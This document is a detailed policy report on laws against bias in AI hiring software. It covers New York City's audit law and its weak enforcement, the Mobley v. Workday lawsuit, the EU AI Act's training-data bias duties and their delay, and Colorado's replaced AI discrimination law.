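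An employer can use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice lists the qualifications or characteristics that the tool assesses and explains how to request an accommodation, such as one for a disability. The employer doesn't have to offer every candidate a human reviewer instead. Auditors can't work for the employer or the software's developer, or have a financial interest in either, but the city doesn't approve or license them.

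The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement. They give a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day.

### The impact ratio

The auditor first works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move on to the next stage. The main result is the impact ratio:

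Impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

If a program shortlists 30% of men and 20% of women, the ratio of women's rate to men's is 20 / 30 = 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests disparate impact, which can be illegal even if unintended. The employer may still be able to justify the difference, for example by showing that the program measures a skill the job requires. A ratio above 0.8 does not guarantee that a practice is legal.

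Under Microsoft's rule for its own hiring tools, the same result would be measured as a gap of ten percentage points. The two measures can rank disparities differently. Rates of 90% and 80% are also ten points apart and have a ratio of 0.89, while rates of 3% and 2% are one point apart but have a lower ratio, 0.67. The ratio is therefore more sensitive for jobs where hundreds of people apply and nearly all are rejected.

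Audits under Local Law 144 must report ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combinations can reveal bias that doesn't show up in the separate ratios. Suppose a program shortlists 30% of white men and of Black women, but 20% of white women and of Black men. If the four groups are equally large, the ratio is 1.0 for both sex and race, but 0.67 for white women and for Black men. The law doesn't require ratios for age or disability.

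Many tools give scores instead of decisions. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can miss bias among the top candidates. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1.0, even if the ten highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only ten people.

The choice of data also affects the result. Auditors normally use records of real applicants and are not allowed to guess anyone's sex or race. Employers that use the same tool can pool their records, so a better average can hide one employer's poor ratio. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

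Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and a rejected applicant could use the published ratio as evidence under them.

### What job seekers could find

In autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. The students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers verified the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed.

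| Employers | Number checked | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

About 5% of the employers had posted an audit, and that figure is probably too high for employers in general. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates or offer many internships, but it also included employers from a pilot study that had collected published audits. The count of notices may be too low, because employers can email the notice to applicants and the students did not apply for any jobs.

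A missing audit is not necessarily a violation. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons the students found nothing. Some are lawful: the employer may not use such a tool, may have correctly decided that the law doesn't cover it, may have emailed the notice, or may have posted the documents somewhere obscure. In other cases the employer may be breaking the law because it doesn't know the law exists, is using the tool while still looking for an auditor, or has hidden the results. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, so the researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, a problem they call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that completed their survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

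The published results look surprisingly good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8 across the 18 employers' 13 different reports. In a companion study, however, auditors said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups before the students began, and it did not respond when the researchers asked about it. This is circumstantial evidence that employers withhold bad results, but it fits their incentives. Publishing a bad ratio can help someone sue the employer, while hiding it risks only the city's fine. Wright and colleagues say that a discrimination case can cost much more than the fine, although the one they cite, against the tutoring company iTutorGroup, settled for $365,000.

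The audits were of little use to applicants. Students often clicked through nearly 20 pages without finding an audit report, and none of the reports explained its figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Even applicants who understood the figures couldn't compare the software with human recruiters, because no law requires a bias audit of recruiters.

The law may have had an effect that the count doesn't capture. One employer told the researchers it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. That leaves fewer biased programs in use, but it reduces discrimination only if the people who replace them are fairer.

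### How the city enforced the law

New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two in that period, according to the compliance website RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

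The lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers obeyed the law. The department asks people who complain to name the tool and explain the suspected violation, but someone who never received a notice may not know that the employer used one. Complaints also got lost. When the state's auditors made test calls to 311, the city's information line, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt recount in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one operator told the caller to complain to the employer.

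The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, none of them confirmed, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the companies' auditors, the data or the way companies had posted the results. The department had not followed its own review procedure or consulted the city's technology office. All 32 companies had already published an audit, so neither review covered employers that had published nothing, where the worst violations are likely to be.

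The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first claim is weak because the department had hardly looked for such evidence. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer complaint instructions, better tracking and closer reviews of audits. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the problems the auditors had found.

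Sources disagree about whether the department may look for violations on its own. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no such power, while Timko and Schmidt write that the department has this power but rarely uses it. The department can at least check what employers publish, as it did in its review of the 32 companies.

Enforcement may become stricter under Sam Levine, who took over the department in 2026 after leading consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, reports that the department has more money, more staff and a new research division. It advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Levine's early priorities also include pricing, subscriptions and other worker protections, and the same staff will have to handle these as well as the hiring law.

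*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026) describes newer state laws that take different approaches. Since January 2026 Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices but no audits. It lets courts consider an employer's efforts to test for bias, an incentive that New York's law lacks.

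### Suing the developer

More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued the company, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him and other applicants by race, age and disability. Other applicants have since joined the case, *Mobley v. Workday*, which now includes claims of sex discrimination. The plaintiffs' main claims are for disparate impact, so they do not have to prove that Workday meant to discriminate.

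The plaintiffs do have to show that the law applies to Workday. American employment discrimination law mainly covers employers, and Workday was not the employer that rejected them. Mobley argued that the company was an employment agency, but the court disagreed because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates. He also argued that Workday acted as the employers' agent. The court found this plausible because Workday's customers had allegedly handed over to it part of their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). The federal laws count an employer's agent as an employer. Without this rule, a company could avoid responsibility by paying an outside firm to reject applicants.

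The court let the case continue on this theory in July 2024. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, had supported the theory in a brief. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The order was addressed to federal agencies, and Mobley's private lawsuit has continued. However, the order makes federal action over a bad New York audit less likely.

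In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval for a collective action on the age claim, which let Mobley notify other rejected applicants aged 40 and over and invite them to join. Workday told the court that employers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system during the period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025). That number covers all rejections, whether or not AI played a part. Lin wrote that the applicants "were allegedly required to compete on unequal footing". Workday replied that the ruling "relies on allegations, not evidence", in a statement quoted by People of Color in Tech (2026).

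Workday's description is fair. As Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, a court deciding whether to dismiss a case asks whether the plaintiffs would have a valid claim if everything in their complaint were true. The rulings therefore establish that a developer can face such a claim, but not that Workday's software treated anyone unfairly.

A June 2026 ruling also let claims under California's discrimination law proceed. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes two points that matter to other developers: Workday can be directly liable for its own conduct as an agent, whether or not its customers are liable, and the state's law can protect applicants who live elsewhere because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Lin dismissed one plaintiff's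 claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, and a new theory based on how Workday hires its own staff, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

By November 2026 more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim. That month Workday asked Lin to break up their collective action and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that it is a software vendor that made none of the hiring decisions, that employers switch on and configure the features, and that there is no evidence the software scored most of the people who joined. The hearing is on March 9, 2027.

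Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the company had to hand over doesn't include it. If so, this is a serious gap in the evidence of bias, because a disparate impact claim depends on comparing older applicants with younger ones, and the 15,000 people in the collective are all from the older group.

The company also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This argument is less persuasive, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly report rejections, whatever software the employer used. A useful test would compare how often older and younger applicants succeeded in each group of employers.

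### What audits and lawsuits reveal, and who pays

A New York audit gives the public a few ratios for one tool but doesn't explain them. A ratio of 0.67 could come from biased training data, the employer's settings or a real difference in qualifications. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law largely lets auditors decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

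A lawsuit can uncover more than an audit because each side can demand documents and data from the other. Workday's filings, for example, describe three disputed features. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits the job, and the third, called Fetch, finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. New York's law would probably not cover Fetch, since it searches for people who haven't applied for the new job. The law would cover the other two only if an employer gave their output enough weight. The city's audits also don't cover the age claim. But a court case examines only what the parties dispute, and much of the evidence may remain confidential.

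In New York the employer is responsible for the audit and liable for the fine, even though most employers rent their tools from a developer. The developer can arrange an audit for its customers but does not have to. In the lawsuit, by contrast, the developer, Workday, has to defend itself and could owe damages. Suing is also a burden on the plaintiffs, partly because it takes so long. The March 2027 hearing will come about four years after Mobley sued and will decide only who can sue together. A statute could divide responsibility between developers and employers in advance, as Colorado tried to do.

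Neither the audit law nor the lawsuit has yet led to a public examination of training data. Employers and their auditors usually have no access to it, according to Wright and colleagues. According to Midpage's summary of *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the plaintiffs allege that Workday's tools rely on flawed training data and reproduce employers' biases. Workday argues that the three features should not be judged together because two different companies built them and trained them on different data. The plaintiffs could win without proving that the training data is flawed, because disparate impact concerns the results of a hiring process. A settlement or judgment could still require Workday to change its data, and the risk of damages gives developers a reason to check their data before anyone sues.

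## The European Union's rules on bias in training data

New York's audit law and the Workday lawsuit concern how hiring software treats applicants. The European Union's AI Act also regulates the data used to train it. Article 10 of the Act will require developers of "high-risk" systems, including programs that screen job applications, to examine their training data for bias and take measures against it. Developers had expected this duty to start in August 2026. In July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to December 2027 for hiring software.

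A lighter rule already applies to developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. They must publish a summary of their training data, but the rule doesn't require them to reduce bias in it.

### What Article 10 requires

A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product or is used in a sensitive field. These fields include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. A developer can argue that its system poses no significant risk even in one of these fields, but it must document its reasons and register the system. A program that ranks job applicants would be unlikely to qualify for this exemption.

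Article 10 covers the data that a developer uses to train, tune and test a system. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10* shows the original and amended wording side by side. The developer has to manage the data properly, which includes considering where it came from, how staff cleaned and labelled it, and what they assume it measures. The duties most relevant to bias are to:

- examine the data for biases that are likely to harm health or safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination
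- take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" those biases
- identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance, and ways to fill them
- use data that is relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors

The data must also suit the people the developer intends the system to be used on, and the place and setting of use. These duties are more specific than a principle of fairness, but none includes a number.

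### A CV-screening program, step by step

Suppose a German company builds a program that ranks CVs and trains it on 100,000 past job applications to its customers. Men sent 60,000 of the applications and women sent 40,000. The applications led to an interview 15% of the time for men and 10% of the time for women.

The company first has to decide whether this data is representative. If men also send about 60% of the applications to the employers that will use the program, the shares match and the representation bias is zero. If the company sold the same program to hospitals to choose nurses, the data probably wouldn't be representative.

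The company then looks for other biases and finds an association bias of five percentage points between gender and interviews, and an impact ratio of 0.67 for women. The program could therefore learn to favor men. The men may have had more of the required experience, so the company also compares men and women with similar qualifications.

If a gap remains, the company has to act. It could count each interviewed woman about 1.6 times, which would raise women's interview rate in the weighted data to 15%. It could also ask recruiters to judge the old applications again without seeing the names, or change how the program learns. Article 10 does not require a particular method. In experiments with text, treating the data for bias has not reliably produced a fairer model, so the company would be wise to test the finished program's rankings too.

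If the program runs on another developer's general model, the company can't inspect the pretraining data. Article 25 of the Act requires the company and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the company needs to meet its obligations. The rule applies even to openly licensed general-purpose models, and the Omnibus added fines for breaking it. Better information should help the company test for bias from pretraining, but it won't remove that bias.

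### Sensitive data

To compare groups, a developer needs to know who belongs to each. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so the developer can compare men with women under the ordinary privacy rules, but comparing ethnic groups requires an exemption. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) discusses the conflict between privacy law and the duty to look for discrimination.

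The exemption used to be in Article 10. The Omnibus moved it to a new Article 4a, which lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. They must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The developer limits re-use of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including replacing names with codes.
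- Only authorised people can see the data, and the developer documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- The developer records why it needed this data and why other data would not have been enough.

The first condition is the hardest to apply. The German company could put Turkish and German names on identical CVs and compare the rankings. This test doesn't use anyone's actual ethnicity, so the company may have to try it first. But it would miss proxies such as postcodes, which differ between groups of real applicants but stay the same on identical CVs. Whether that makes it strictly necessary to use data on applicants' actual ethnicity is a matter of judgement. James Davenport, who leads the group writing the European standard on datasets,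 asked in his June 2025 slides, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, how anyone could standardise the phrases "strictly necessary" and "cannot be effectively fulfilled".

The fourth condition may also hinder outside audits. New York's law depends on an independent auditor who compares applicants by race, but Article 4a appears to bar companies from sharing sensitive data with outsiders.

The Omnibus extended the exemption to deployers, and to developers of systems and models that are not high-risk. An employer that meets the same conditions can now check for itself whether a program ranks ethnic minorities lower. However, the new text explicitly creates no obligation to look for bias, and an employer that has never asked applicants about their ethnicity still has no data to compare.

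In January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor commented on the proposal, recommending that such processing remain limited to what is strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, according to National Law Review. The final text keeps the words "strictly necessary" and applies all six conditions to those newly covered. Article 4a already applies, but Article 10 does not yet. The European Parliament and Council wanted developers to be able to test their data lawfully before the main duties begin.

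### What the employer has to do

If a supermarket chain buys the German company's program, it will be a deployer and will have to follow Article 26, whose full text is on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The chain must use the program according to the developer's instructions, monitor how it works, assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the program's logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using the program on them, and inform its own staff and their representatives if the program will affect them, for example in promotions.

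If the supermarket has reason to think that the program poses a risk to people's rights, it must stop using it and inform the developer and the authorities. It must also make sure that the program's input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that it controls that data. An employer's control is limited because it can't choose who applies, but it can decide which documents and questions the program uses.

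Article 26 does not require the supermarket to compare interview rates for men and women, which is the main requirement of New York's law. If the German company's instructions tell customers to compare the rates every month, the supermarket has to do so, because it must monitor the program on the basis of those instructions. But a developer has little reason to add work that might put off buyers or expose a fault in its product.

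### General-purpose models

Since August 2025, Article 53 has required developers that release a general-purpose model in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. This applies to open models too. Developers whose models were already on the market before then have until August 2027. The summary must cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning, and follow a template from the European Commission, the EU's executive.

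The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) divides the summary into three sections. The first identifies the model and the types of content, such as text or images, and gives the amount of each type as one of three very broad ranges. The second lists the sources, including large public datasets, scraped websites, users' data and machine-generated data. The third covers how the developer processed the data, mainly in relation to copyright and illegal content.

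For scraped data, the developer has to name the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

The Commission suggests that companies building on a model could use the summaries to assess the diversity of its data and help prevent discrimination. The domain list might show, for example, that hardly any of the main sources are African. But developers don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources, so nobody could use a summary to calculate a group's share of the data. A summary would also be unlikely to reveal what a filter had removed, such as the pages in African American English that C4's blocklist deleted.

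A developer can therefore comply with this rule without measuring or reducing bias. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". These could in principle include large-scale discrimination, but assessing and reducing such risks is different from examining a dataset, which Article 10 requires.

### What developers have published

Developers were slow to comply. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, days after the duty began, and Google released Gemini 3 that November. According to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral described their training data only briefly in their models' documentation. None of the three came close to the detail in the template. *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, published by Tech Policy Press, found that open-source developers were ahead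 of the large companies. One of them, Hugging Face, had published detailed templates by January 2026, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) found only five summaries in an exhaustive search up to January 12. By August 2, 2026, when the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, knew of 39 summaries and thought that 20 models still lacked one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). AIAL's later survey, *GPAI Training Transparency*, covers 80. The threat of fines probably contributed to the increase, but the researchers may also have become better at finding summaries.

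They had to search for the summaries because the EU keeps no central list. Kieran Maynard, who collects them, found a PDF report from Google, filled-in forms from Meta and OpenAI, and a "data summary card" from Microsoft. Some turned up only through an academic survey or model cards on Hugging Face.

AIAL graded 38 of the first 39 summaries. Most got a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness, because they were too vague to act on. These grades reflect the group's reading of what the law requires, and the AI Office might be more lenient.

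One example is the summary for Grok 4.5, the first from Elon Musk's company xAI. It places the model's training data in the largest size range for text, images, audio and video, and reports using all six of the template's categories of data source. Maynard concludes in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that the answers about sources reveal differences between developers, while the size ranges often group very different models together. Knowing that a developer trained on its users' data, for example, helps someone concerned about bias, because those users may differ from the general public. The size range doesn't help them, because a large dataset can be as unbalanced as a small one.

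The AI Office can demand corrections and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is investigating compliance, according to AIAL, which cites the news site Euractiv. AIAL doesn't report any fines. The AI Office won't check every work in a dataset, so an inaccurate summary could be hard to detect.

California has a similar law, AB 2013 (the Training Data Transparency Act), which calls for a "high-level summary" of the training data. The first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic described their data broadly, without details of particular datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). The EU's template is more demanding, mainly because of the list of domains.

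### Why the EU postponed Article 10

The Omnibus moved the dates for high-risk systems and left those for training summaries alone.

| Rule | Who must comply | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10, hiring software | Developers | August 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Article 26, hiring software | Deployers | August 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Both articles, AI in regulated products | Developers and deployers | August 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
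| Training summary, new models | Developers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Training summary, older models | Developers of general-purpose models | August 2027 | Unchanged |

The main argument for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. Authorities presume that a developer who follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognised, meets the matching requirement of the Act. Without a standard, each developer has to work out what "sufficiently representative" means, and an authority may later disagree. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU wanted companies to have the standards and guidelines before the requirements started. According to the Omnibus, there were also delays in setting up the national authorities that will supervise the rules, and keeping the original date would have led to much higher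 costs.

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 from two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Both bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended one in August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) agreed on exceptional measures to deliver the standards by the end of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts. A year later, they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management.

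The two most relevant standards, on managing bias and on dataset quality, were still in development in July 2026, according to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from the German standards body DIN, gives November 2026 as the date for a draft of the bias standard. Developers can already use a 2024 international specification on treating unwanted bias in programs that classify people or predict numbers. But *Standardised bias?* notes that the specification is not a standard, so following it doesn't give a developer the same legal protection as following a standard would.

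The argument against the delay is that it hurts job applicants. It doesn't make biased hiring programs legal, because EU law already prohibits discrimination in hiring. But until December 2027, Article 10 won't require developers to look for bias, and Article 26 won't require employers to tell applicants that they use a hiring program. Developers could also do many of the checks without a European standard. The German company, for example, could calculate the interview rates in its training data in an afternoon.

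The delay also leaves more systems outside the rules. High-risk systems already on the market before the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. If the German company first sells its program in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version to new customers without complying with Article 10. The exemption covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so employers that use the program would not have to comply with Article 26 either. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the postponement gives developers 16 more months to qualify for it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless of the exemption. For other software, the exemption's effect depends on which updates count as significant, since many AI products change every few months.

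Other critics object that the Omnibus does too little to relax the Act. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". On this view the EU has merely postponed the problem, which is a fair description of Article 10, since the Omnibus left its duties on bias and representative data in place. Unless the standards arrive well before December 2027, developers will face the same uncertainty again.

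### Can anyone check compliance?

The formula for representation bias can partly measure whether a dataset is "sufficiently representative". For hiring software, a sensible target is the mix of people who will apply. Someone still has to choose which groups to compare and how large a distance from the target is acceptable. A dataset that matches the applicants by sex may include hardly any disabled people or older women. Employers often don't know their applicants' ethnicity or disabilities, so in those cases even the target is a guess. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, the planned dataset standard defines metrics and methods for assessing representativeness.

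An inspector can also check whether a developer looked for bias and took measures to reduce it. Comparing the rankings from versions of the system trained on the original and the treated data can show whether those measures worked.

"Appropriate" is harder to test. Suppose the treatment cuts the gap between men and women from five percentage points to three. Existing methods can confirm the three-point gap, but they can't determine whether it is small enough, or whether the developer should have given up some accuracy to cut it to one point. StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* describes the planned bias standard as covering bias that developers and deployers don't want "according to their specification of the AI system". If the final version lets companies set the acceptable gap themselves, it will have the same weakness as Microsoft's fairness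 goals.

The German company will mostly check its own work before it sells the program. Among the sensitive fields, only biometrics currently involves assessment by an outside body. After the sale, national authorities can investigate. Public bodies that enforce discrimination law can obtain the company's documentation through those authorities if they need it for their work. Rejected applicants have no right to the documents, so they would have to persuade one of these bodies to examine them.

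## Colorado's law on discrimination by AI, and its replacement

The European Union postponed but kept its requirement to check training data for bias. Colorado adopted a broader requirement in 2024, postponed it, and repealed it in May 2026 before it applied to anyone. The replacement, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, requires companies to tell people about AI-assisted decisions and give them a chance to challenge them, but it doesn't require anyone to look for discrimination.

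### A duty of reasonable care

Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 on May 17, 2024, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026). Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, calls it the country's first comprehensive state AI law. The law covered "high-risk" systems, which help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan, insurance or another important service.

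Developers and deployers would both have had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Algorithmic discrimination meant unlawful treatment or results that put people at a disadvantage because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. Reasonable care, a common standard in American law, requires a company to take the precautions that a sensible company would take, but not to prevent every bad result. Since nobody can be sure in advance which precautions are enough, the act also listed specific duties.

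Deployers would have had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact and review it every year for discrimination. Developers would have had to give deployers a summary of the training data and explain how they had examined it for bias, duties close to the European ones on data. Developers would also have had to tell the state's Attorney General when they learned of a risk of discrimination, and deployers when they found that it had happened. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026), a law firm's note for employers, called the requirements "onerous".

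### Two years of objections

Polis and the technology industry wanted changes from the day he signed the act, because they feared it would hold back innovation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). In 2025 the legislature moved the start date from February 1, 2026 to June 30, 2026, to allow time for revisions (StateScoop, 2026). In March 2026 a working group that Polis had set up published a proposal that dropped the bias audits and detailed plans for reducing bias, and concentrated on notices to the public.

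The federal government also put pressure on the states in December 2025, when President Trump issued an executive order creating an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws (Barnes & Thornburg, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, 2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the government had to persuade a court to block it.

Its opportunity came on April 9, 2026, when Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado's Attorney General, Phil Weiser. The company made six constitutional claims, according to the summary and court record in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. It argued, among other things, that the act would violate developers' freedom of speech by forcing them to promote Colorado's views on topics such as racial justice.

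The Justice Department joined the case on April 24. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) describes this as the federal government's first attempt to overturn a state AI law under the December order. The order may explain why the government acted, but the judge let it join under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which allows the government to join an equal-protection case if the US Attorney General certifies that the case is important to the public. The Justice Department's press release (2026) doesn't mention the order.

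The government made two arguments, both based on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. One was that the act's exemption for AI that companies use to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination" permitted discrimination against everyone else. Even if a court agreed, legislators could delete the exemption and keep the duty of care.

The government's other argument was that results will always differ somewhat between groups, so a company that fears liability will adjust its system until they don't, and "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". Balancing a dataset by gender, as Google DeepMind has done, could count as such calibration. If the Constitution barred states from encouraging calibration, other laws against unintentional discrimination would be at risk along with Colorado's act. But the government assumed that companies would respond by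 treating groups differently. A lender could also narrow a racial gap by correcting bad data or dropping an irrelevant question, which treats every applicant alike. No court has ruled on either argument.

### What the court order suspended

On April 27 Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung approved a pause that xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser had requested. His order bars Weiser from investigating or penalising violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, a temporary block on the law. xAI has to file that request within 28 days after the state adopts final rules. By mid-November it had not filed.

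In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement of the new act was suspended because of the lawsuit. The order's wording supports this, even though xAI sued over the old act. The order covers the 2024 act "or any legislation replacing or amending" it from the legislative session in which the new act passed, and it is not limited to enforcement against xAI.

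The pause has made no practical difference so far because neither act has applied to anyone, but that could change from January. For example, if the state adopted its rules on December 15, xAI would have until January 12 to file its request. If the court then ruled on March 1, the Attorney General could not pursue violations up to March 15. The court based the order on an agreement between the parties, so it isn't evidence that either law is unconstitutional.

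### What the new act requires

Legislators introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on May 1. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and Polis signed it on May 14. State Representative Brianna Titone, who had co-sponsored the 2024 act, also co-sponsored this bill.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when a program's output "materially influences" an important decision about someone, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result. New York's audit law is narrower because it doesn't cover an employer that gives a program's ranking slightly less than half the weight. California's new rules start on the same day as Colorado's but apply only when a program substantially replaces human judgement, as Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC*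 (2026).

The table compares the main duties in the two Colorado acts.

| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Developers and deployers | Gone |
| Risk programme, impact assessments and yearly reviews | Deployers | Gone |
| Reports to the Attorney General about discrimination | Developers and deployers | Gone |
| Documentation for deployers | Included how the developer had examined the data for bias | Categories of training data, known limits and instructions |
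| Notice before a decision | Required | Kept; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after a rejection | Main reasons | The program's role, with more details on request |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Required | Kept |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Dividing fault in discrimination suits | No rule | New |

The replacement law mainly dropped provisions about discrimination and kept provisions about information. A developer must describe the categories of data it used for training "to the extent known". For a hiring program, "past job applications and interview results" might be enough, although that description wouldn't show how many of the applicants were women.

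The developer must also disclose known limitations and risks. If it tests its program and finds that women score lower than equally qualified men, it should presumably tell its customers. A developer that never runs the test has no such finding to disclose, so this duty falls only on developers careful enough to test.

Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the office must give a company 60 days to fix a violation if it considers a fix possible, though it can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so little staff time, Colorado may rely on complaints, as New York did with little success.

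The act also exempts many organisations that other laws regulate. Insurers that follow Colorado's existing rules on algorithms count as complying, and most of the act doesn't apply to health-care providers covered by federal privacy law. Both still have to follow it when they hire people.

### Who pays for discrimination

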